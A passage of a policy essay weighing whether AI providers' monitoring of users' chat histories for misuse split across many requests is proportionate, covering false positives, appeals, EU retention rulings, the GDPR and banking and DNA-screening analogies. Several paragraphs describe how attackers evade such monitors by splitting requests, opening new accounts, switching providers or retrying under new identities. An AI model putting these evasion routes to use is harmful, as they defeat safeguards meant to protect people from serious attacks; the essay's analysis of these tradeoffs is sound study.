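Deleting text early makes appeals harder, but the provider could let the user keep the evidence. For each conversation, the provider would store a short code calculated from the text and a random number, and the user would keep the text and the number. If she appealed, she could submit both, and the provider could recalculate the code to confirm that she hadn't changed anything. The code alone would reveal practically nothing about what she had asked. This would fail if she lost her copy. She might also submit only the conversations that helped her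 case, though the provider could see from the remaining codes that others existed.

Systems that prevent staff from reading conversations have a similar problem with appeals. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, argues that encryption and secure hardware can support safety checks without routine human access, but lists appeals among the difficulties. Someone has to see enough evidence to correct a mistake, and in such a system the user has to provide it.

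A successful appeal should also remove the mistaken flag and any score based on it, so that neither counts against the researcher later.

### Why no option minimises both costs

A provider could eliminate both the privacy loss and the false positives by switching the monitor off, but it also wants to stop attacks.

Suppose 100 legitimate researchers and one attacker send identical requests, and the provider is determined to stop the attacker. If it collects nothing else about them, it has to refuse all 101, which makes 100 false positives. Now suppose it offers verified access, and 80 of the researchers get it but the attacker doesn't. False positives fall to 20, but 80 people have handed over their identity documents, and most of them have probably also accepted continued monitoring.

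The 20 researchers who remain unverified may be worse off than before if the provider had been lenient. One sender in 101 was an attacker before, but now one unverified sender in 21 is. A flag on an unverified user is therefore more likely to be correct, so the provider has more reason to refuse all unverified users. Those researchers might include people who couldn't afford a paid plan or had a good reason not to give their name.

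Anonymous credentials would be a real improvement, because the 80 could qualify without revealing their names to the provider. But the provider would still link each person's requests to a lasting code, and researchers without a credential would still face refusals. Not linking the requests would protect privacy better but make a returning attacker harder to recognise. A response milder than refusal would reduce the harm to the remaining 20 without collecting more data, but it would also give the attacker some of the same help.

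The router researcher would probably do best if the provider kept only a short history of her security questions, accepted an anonymous professional credential, and openly switched her to a weaker model when the evidence against her was weak. The provider would still have a record of her thirty questions, and the weaker model might not be able to help her confirm the flaw.

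## Whether monitoring users' histories is proportionate

If every way of detecting split-up misuse burdens legitimate users, a provider needs to show that the burden is justified. The usual test is *proportionality*, which requires an intrusion to serve a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for that aim, and do no more harm than good. The philosopher Kevin Macnish, in *Justifying Surveillance*, uses eight principles, including a just cause, a chance of success, necessity, and discrimination between the right targets and everyone else.

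The case for monitoring users' histories has four premises:

1. Split-up misuse can cause grave harm.
2. Users' histories reveal some of this misuse.
3. No less intrusive method would prevent as much of it.
4. The harm that monitoring prevents outweighs the burden on legitimate users.

The argument needs all four, and they may hold for one kind of monitoring but not for another.

### How well the first three premises hold

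The first premise is easy to accept because it requires only that grave harm be possible. A critic can answer that possibility isn't enough, because misuse split across requests may be rare. Many of the pieces are also available from textbooks or other models, so a single provider may be able to prevent very little. Defenders can point to the 2025 espionage campaign, which broke into several organisations, and argue that precautions shouldn't wait for a mass-casualty attack. That is a good reply for biological weapons and large intrusions, but it doesn't support monitoring for minor offences. The premise therefore justifies monitoring only a few topics.

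Critics can challenge the second premise by pointing out that capable attackers escape monitoring while ordinary users are watched. An attacker can open many accounts, spread requests over several providers or run an open model at home, whereas an ordinary user has one account, often in her own name, and no reason to hide. In the retest by Sun and colleagues, attackers who could retry under new identities eventually got past every monitor that kept false positives within the limits.

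Defenders of monitoring reply that it can be useful without catching everyone. Extra accounts and hardware take time and money to set up, and each extra step is another chance for the attacker to make a mistake. Some dangerous people are also careless. Livelsberger apparently did not try to disguise his questions, and even a state-sponsored group attracted attention by sending requests for so long.

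Catching careless attackers justifies monitoring users' histories only if those attackers would have done serious harm. Suppose a monitor catches nine attackers out of ten, but the one who escapes accounts for 95% of the potential harm. The monitor's recall is 90%, but it prevents at most 5% of the harm. Published tests count attacks or attackers, so they don't measure how much of the potential harm comes from people a history monitor could catch.

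The best evidence against the third premise comes from the companies that want to monitor users' histories. OpenAI designed a system in which the customer keeps the text, and Anthropic adopted a similar one after first calling its own retention essential. A provider could also keep histories only for dangerous subjects. Defenders of the premise can correctly answer that these methods still keep a history somewhere, but this supports only the narrower claim that a provider has to connect requests for a while. It doesn't show that the provider has to keep every customer's text in a form its staff can read.

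### When acting on a flag does more good than harm

The fourth premise is a comparison, and a simple rule makes it more precise. Let *p* be the monitor's precision, *H* the harm that acting on a flag averts if the user is an attacker, and *C* the cost if she is innocent. On average, acting on one flag averts *p* × *H* and costs innocent users (1 − *p*) × *C*. It does more good than harm only if:

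H / C > (1 − p) / p

For the hypothetical monitor with a precision of 0.9%, the right-hand side is about 110, so the harm averted must be at least 110 times the cost to an innocent user. If one account in a thousand belongs to an attacker, the same monitor has a precision of 47%, and the harm averted need only be slightly greater than the cost.

Suppose first that a petty fraudster would steal $1,000, and that a ban has only a 50% chance of stopping him because he may move to another service. *H* is then $500. If a wrongful ban costs an innocent user $500, roughly what log4j reported losing, the ratio is 1. At 0.9% precision, the provider would impose about $55,000 of losses on innocent users to prevent $500 of fraud. If a one-minute check were just as effective and cost an innocent user only $1 of her time, the ratio would be 500, and the check would be worth making.

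Now suppose the attacker is planning to kill 1,000 people. If each death prevented is worth $10 million, close to the values US agencies use when they assess safety rules, preventing all of them is worth $10 billion. *H* is smaller because most such plans would fail and a ban might not stop the rest. If the plan has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding and a ban removes a tenth of that chance, *H* is $1 million. The ratio of *H* to the $500 cost of a ban is then 2,000, far above 110. If the plan has only a one in 100,000 chance, the ratio falls to 20 and the ban fails the test.

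Far fewer people plan mass murder than fraud, so using the same precision for both threats overstates the monitor's precision for mass murder. If one user in ten million were planning such an attack, and the monitor had the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be about 0.009%. The required ratio would rise to about 11,000, so even the $1 million case would no longer justify a ban. It could still justify an hour's delay, a weaker answer, or a further review before any harsher action against the user.

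The rule covers only what to do about a flag. To decide whether to run the monitor at all, a provider also has to count the privacy cost to each monitored user, *M*:

attackers flagged × H > innocent users flagged × C + all monitored users × M

In the example with a million accounts, the monitor flags 9 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users. If each wrongful ban costs $500, the total is $500,000, and each correct flag would have to avert at least $55,600 of harm to justify it. If each user would pay $1 to avoid being monitored, the privacy cost adds $1 million and raises that minimum to about $167,000. Harm from attacks that a stateless monitor would have stopped should not count toward the minimum.

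Nobody can estimate these numbers reliably. *H* depends on how likely an attack was and whether the attacker would have gone elsewhere, and people disagree about what privacy is worth. The rule can still exclude some policies, such as closing accounts at 0.9% precision to prevent small frauds, which no plausible figures would justify.

### Adding up losses across different people

A deeper objection is that the rule should not add these losses together. The philosopher John Rawls criticised utilitarianism for treating gains and losses to different people as if they happened to one person. If the biology student loses her account before an exam, somebody else gets the extra safety, so she can reasonably object that a favourable total does not justify her loss.

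T. M. Scanlon, another philosopher, compared individuals' complaints instead of adding them up. On his approach, trivial losses to many people can't outweigh a grave loss to one. This favors the student if the alternative to banning her is a tiny loss to each of many fraud victims. But it also favors people who might die in an attack, since each has a stronger complaint than someone whose chats a provider scanned. His approach therefore doesn't count against monitoring in general. Much depends on whether a person's complaint should weaken as the harm becomes less likely, which philosophers dispute.

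People who have done nothing to make themselves liable to surveillance can also object that the intrusion on them is intended. In the ethics of war, harm to bystanders is easier to justify as a side effect than when the attacker intends it. *Out of Proportion?*, by Lippert-Rasmussen and Kira Vrist Rønn, proposes a separate category of proportionality, "wide proportionality +", for deliberate intrusion on people who are not liable to it. History monitoring fits that category. Mistakenly banning the vaccine researcher is an unwanted side effect, but the provider does intend to examine her requests, because it can't find attackers without examining everyone's.

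Philosophers also disagree about which benefits and harms to count. Macnish (2015), in *An Eye for an Eye*, argues that only certain ones should count when judging whether surveillance is proportionate. On such a view, a provider probably couldn't count the sales it gains by reassuring governments about its models. *The teleological account of proportional surveillance* discusses an upper limit on how bad surveillance can be, whatever it achieves, which opponents of pure cost-benefit reasoning might also want.

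The European research project SURVEILLE included a limit on intrusion in its method for assessing surveillance technologies. According to its *D4.10 Synthesis report from WP4*, assessors give a technology one score for usability and another for its intrusion on fundamental rights, then compare the two. But some surveillance methods are so intrusive that they are legally impermissible, however high their usability score.

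A limit of this kind suits history monitoring better than the bare rule. A provider could decide never to close an account or call the police because of a score alone, then use expected costs to choose among the milder responses. The student would still bear a burden for other people's benefit, but it would be limited, and the provider could compensate her for mistakes.

### Consent, private terms and automated reading

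Providers can argue that users consented. If a toxicologist accepted terms that allow safety checks, monitoring her may need no further justification.

Most users probably don't know what they have accepted. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82% of survey respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive, and it cites research in which most users neither understood providers' terms nor trusted companies to use the data responsibly. In a DuckDuckGo survey of 2,000 adults, reported in Hi-News.ru's *Женщина думала, что переписка с ИИ приватна. Но к ней пришла полиция* (2026), only 25% knew that the authorities could obtain chats through the courts. DuckDuckGo sells private search and has an interest in such a result, but the result is consistent with the other survey.

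Better notices would fix some of that ignorance, but the man with pesticide poisoning never agreed to anything, and his daughter's chats contain his medical details. Consent also suits this purpose badly because the GDPR requires that people be able to withdraw it at any time, and an attacker would do so at once. If the provider refuses to serve anyone who withdraws, consent is a condition of using the service rather than a free choice.

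A provider can defend monitoring users' histories on the grounds that it owns the service and people can go elsewhere, just as a bookshop may put cameras on its shelves. This argument has considerable legal force in the United States, where the constitutional limits on searches restrain the government and not a company that examines its own records. The provider can add that a private company can't imprison anyone.

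A provider can, however, ban someone from a tool she needs for work, or send her words to authorities who can imprison her. Being able to choose another provider helps little if all the leading ones monitor. Forrester objected that Anthropic decides the scope and sensitivity of its safeguards, and so what counts as an acceptable risk for its customers, without any real public governance. Providers' right to set terms is therefore a good reason to let them choose among reasonable safeguards, but not a reason to think that whatever they choose is proportionate.

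The claim that automated reading isn't surveillance has some merit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* defines surveillance as close and sustained attention to a particular person or group for a particular reason. A one-off check of a message doesn't fit that definition. A history monitor comes much closer because it follows one person for a purpose, even if no employee ever opens the user's file.

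*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes software that looks for risks of psychological harm only in a model's answers, not in what users write. The paper warns against using the results to judge particular users or conversations. A provider could use such software to improve a model with little surveillance, but couldn't use it to stop an attacker, because that requires reaching a conclusion about a particular user.

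### The European rulings on keeping everyone's data

Courts in the European Union have dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade. Governments wanted telephone and internet companies to keep records about all their customers in case the police later needed some of the records. These were mostly metadata, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The table shows the EU Court of Justice's main decisions.

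| Ruling | What the Court examined | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Rights Ireland (2014) | An EU directive that made companies keep nearly everyone's metadata for 6 to 24 months | The directive was invalid |
| Tele2 Sverige and Watson (2016) | Swedish and British retention laws | States may not require general retention even to fight serious crime, but may require targeted retention |
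| La Quadrature du Net (2020) | French and Belgian laws | States may require general retention for a limited time during a serious threat to national security |
| SpaceNet (2022) | A German law with periods of 4 and 10 weeks | Short periods do not make general retention lawful |
| La Quadrature du Net II (2024) | A French scheme to identify people who share copyrighted files | States may let an authority identify suspects from internet addresses, if companies keep that data strictly apart from other data |

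In the first of these cases, the Court objected that the directive covered people with not even a remote connection to serious crime. SpaceNet is the closest to the dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule, because Germany lost even though it had kept the retention periods short. The Court reasoned that even a few weeks of metadata about everyone can reveal a great deal about their private lives.

The Court was more permissive in the 2024 case. *CJEU Case C-470/21 / Judgment* (2024), a page by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), lists the conditions. Companies must keep different kinds of data in "genuinely watertight separation", so that nobody can combine them into a detailed profile, and may keep them no longer than is strictly necessary. Before the authority links a repeat offender's identity to the titles of the works that person shared, a court or independent body must carry out a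 review that isn't entirely automated. An outside body must also check the system regularly, including how reliably it detects offences.

Verfassungsblog's *The Unbearable Lightness of Interfering with the Right to Privacy* (2024) criticises the Court of Justice of the European Union for applying a lower standard of scrutiny and so encouraging states to try general retention again. That prediction has held up fairly well. On 3 September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court, proposed extending its 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data. According to the Court's summary, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would allow general retention under strict conditions, including watertight separation, but found that Belgium's 2022 law didn't meet them. In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet* (2026), Berthélémy and Lund, who work for the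 digital rights groups EDRi and IT-Pol Denmark, see the opinion as an invitation to mass retention. The opinion doesn't bind the Court, as Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms* (2026) notes.

The Court also considered false positives in a 2022 case about software that screens air passengers. It noted that human reviewers had rejected at least five out of six of the software's matches in 2018 and 2019. A precision of one in six is poor, though far better than 0.9%. The Court still upheld the system, but it read the law narrowly to require that a person check every match before the authorities acted on it. It also ruled out self-learning software that could change its own criteria. In the 2020 La Quadrature du Net case, it had already required a person to re-examine the results of automated metadata analysis before they could lead to a measure against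 anyone.

### What carries over to a company

All these rulings concern laws that states impose. Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves to keep or analyse chats, and no ruling in the table makes that unlawful. An AI company also receives the user's message to answer it, whereas a telephone company only carries messages to somebody else.

Chats are content, so in one respect they need more protection than the data in those cases. In the 2015 Schrems case, the Court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. A history monitor also combines separate pieces of information to reach a conclusion about a person, which the 2024 ruling is meant to prevent. A provider can't fully separate data that it needs to connect, but it could keep names and payment details apart from the chats until a human reviewer confirms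 a flag.

A company that serves people in the EU does have to follow the GDPR. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, contains several rules that bear directly on history monitoring:

- *Purpose limitation.* A company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse them in an incompatible way. A provider that wants to search chats for misuse should say so from the start.
- *Storage limitation.* It may keep data that identify people only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of days, so the provider must be able to justify its own.
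- *Accuracy.* It must take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This is a strong argument for deleting a mistaken flag after a successful appeal.
- *Legitimate interests.* It may process data without consent if this is necessary for an interest of its own or somebody else's, unless the user's rights outweigh that interest.

Legitimate interests are the most plausible legal basis for a history monitor. The GDPR's introductory text, reproduced in VeraSafe's *Recital 47 Overriding legitimate interest*, accepts fraud prevention as such an interest. It also says that users' rights may prevail when users don't reasonably expect the processing, so the survey results on what users know also matter legally.

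The Court explained how strict this test is in a 2023 case between Meta, which owns Facebook, and Germany's competition authority. Meta had linked users' accounts to data about their activity on other websites. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a company that relies on legitimate interests must tell users what the interest is and do only what is strictly necessary for it. A national court must also check whether the company could reasonably achieve the same result as effectively by less restrictive means. This requirement is the legal form of the third premise of the argument for monitoring, and it binds private companies. The alternatives used by OpenAI and Anthropic would weaken the case of a provider that insisted on keeping the text itself.

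The Court also interpreted the other justifications narrowly. A company can justify processing as necessary for a contract only if the contract's main purpose can't be achieved without it, and a chatbot can answer questions without scoring the person who asks them. A dominant company can obtain valid consent, but its dominance counts against a finding that users consented freely, and the company must prove that they did.

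Reports to the police need a separate legal basis. Clifford Chance's *European Court of Justice in Facebook Ruling Clarifies Interplay* (2023) explains that the Court ruled out legitimate interests as a ground for disclosing data to help the authorities prevent, detect or prosecute crime. On this reading, a provider could have a legitimate interest in stopping misuse of its own product, but not in fighting crime generally. To report a user, it might still rely on a legal duty to report or, when somebody's life is in danger, on the need to protect that life.

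The GDPR also prohibits companies from processing health information unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests are not on that list. In the Meta case, the Court added that the prohibition covers information about other people, which would include the poisoned father. A monitor that reads every conversation will read about illness, so providers may need explicit consent or a specific law for part of their monitoring, though no ruling has settled how this applies to chatbots.

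Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. A single refused answer probably isn't significant enough, but losing an account that someone needs for work may well be. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as the decision if another company relies heavily on it, so a token human review of a safety score might not be enough to avoid Article 22.

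Some of this may change, because the EU's governments agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the amendments as simplification. noyb, the privacy group that Schrems leads, attacks the plan in *AI* (2026), saying that companies would generally be presumed to have an overriding legitimate interest when they process data "in the context of AI". If so, a history monitor that uses AI would be much easier to defend. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) describes the same text more mildly, saying that it clarifies the legal bases and keeps safeguards. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the governments dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) notes that the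 European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, so none of these changes were law.

From 2021, a temporary exception to EU privacy rules let messaging services voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that the exception expired on 3 April 2026, after Parliament rejected an extension by 307 votes to 306. The privacy rules protect messages between people, so they probably don't cover a chat with a machine. But the episode shows that European lawmakers don't regard scanning as harmless merely because a company chose to do it.

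### Banks that watch for split deposits

Supporters of history monitoring can point to banking, which has done something similar for decades. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report, known as structuring, is a crime. Banks therefore watch for series of smaller deposits, each lawful on its own. They report customers whose pattern looks suspicious and aren't allowed to tell them.

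Monitoring bank deposits is a precedent for inferring a purpose from harmless-looking parts, but deposits are much easier to combine than questions. Three deposits of $4,000 total $12,000, which a bank can compare with a publicly stated legal threshold. An AI provider has no similar calculation for deciding when questions about a virus amount to an attempt to build a weapon. Banks also need deposit records to know how much money a customer has, whereas a provider could delete a temporary chat as soon as it ended.

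Even with such a clear rule, the system has hurt innocent people. In 2013 the US tax authority seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small cash-only restaurant in Iowa and had made many deposits below $10,000. She said she had kept them small to save the bank paperwork. The government never charged her with a crime, and it dropped the case in late 2014 after newspapers covered it. A Treasury inspector's audit in 2017 found that most of the structuring seizures it sampled involved legally earned money, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures.

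These were false positives if the purpose was to catch drug dealers and money launderers, though not all were in the legal sense, because structuring is an offence even when the money is clean. The comparison therefore supports monitoring for a pattern, but not severe action on the pattern alone. It also suggests mistakes can persist for years when the person affected can't see the report about her.

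### DNA suppliers that watch for split orders

Many commercial suppliers of custom-made DNA compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Someone could try to order a dangerous sequence in pieces, but a supplier that keeps its records can check earlier orders too. US guidance from 2010 recommended keeping these records for at least eight years, which makes 30 days of chats look modest.

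Screening DNA orders has a similar purpose to monitoring users' histories. The individual pieces have legitimate uses, attackers are extremely rare, and the worst outcome is catastrophic. But the burden on customers is very different. Most DNA customers are laboratories rather than private individuals, and a list of their orders doesn't reveal a divorce or a sick parent. If a vaccine researcher's order causes concern, the supplier can call her institution and ship the DNA a few days later. Chatbot providers also have no complete equivalent of the database that DNA suppliers check orders against.

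DNA screening has the same gap between companies. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A supplier can't tell from its own records what a customer bought from the others. Pooling records would let suppliers see more, but it would also expose each customer's research. SecureDNA, a free screening system, avoids part of that problem by using encryption to check an order without revealing the sequence.

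The analogy with monitoring DNA orders is a good argument for keeping histories of requests in a few dangerous fields, from customers who have shown that they work in them, but a poor one for keeping everyone's conversations. Monitoring DNA orders may also prevent more harm per record, because an attacker who can't buy DNA has to make it, whereas one who can't use Claude can ask another model.

### The argument over what AI companies should do

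Anthropic and OpenAI both favour examining a user's requests together. Some supporters want companies to go further and warn the authorities. In 2026, the legal scholar Lior proposed that AI companies could owe a narrow duty to protect or warn potential victims. The proposal is modelled on a 1976 Californian ruling about therapists whose patients threaten somebody. British Columbia's lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge is based on a similar idea.

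Supporters of monitoring can cite cases in which a report apparently helped. СЕГА's *Разговорите с ChatGPT могат да стигнат до съда*, which relays a review by the *Washington Post*, describes a man who told ChatGPT about plans to hurt his former girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, and a court later convicted him. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic reported that she had written to Claude about shooting at a sheriff's office. Her guilt was still undecided when Hi-News.ru described the case. Both users stated their threats openly, so neither case shows that a company needs to infer a user's purpose from a long history.

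Opponents worry about the effects on people other than the intended targets. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, who fears that criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes, could no longer rely on confidentiality. The novelist John Darnielle doubted that sending police to somebody in a crisis would help. The law professor Andrew Ferguson, whom СЕГА cites, warned that the police could gain access to people's whole private lives as chatbots spread into more areas.

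Others accept some monitoring but want outside control of it. De Mello Barreto argued in 2025 that any legal duty to monitor and report AI misuse should come with data minimisation, proper legal process and independent oversight. Christakis objected in 2026 that companies decide in private whom to report and disclose little about their criteria, numbers or error rates.

In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) discuss all three scholars and then test the policies of six large US AI companies, using 27 public documents. No company disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to report a user, or whether it would tell the user afterwards.

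They also propose conditions for such reports, based on the rules that let therapists and email providers break confidentiality. The threatened harm must be serious, and the company must base its judgement on facts or good faith. Normally there should be an identifiable target, and a person should review the case before the company reports it. The woman who threatened the sheriff's office had named a target. The penetration tester, the student and the journalist have not threatened anyone. About 99 in 100 of the hypothetical monitor's flags are wrong, so a flag gives a company little reason to believe that they will.
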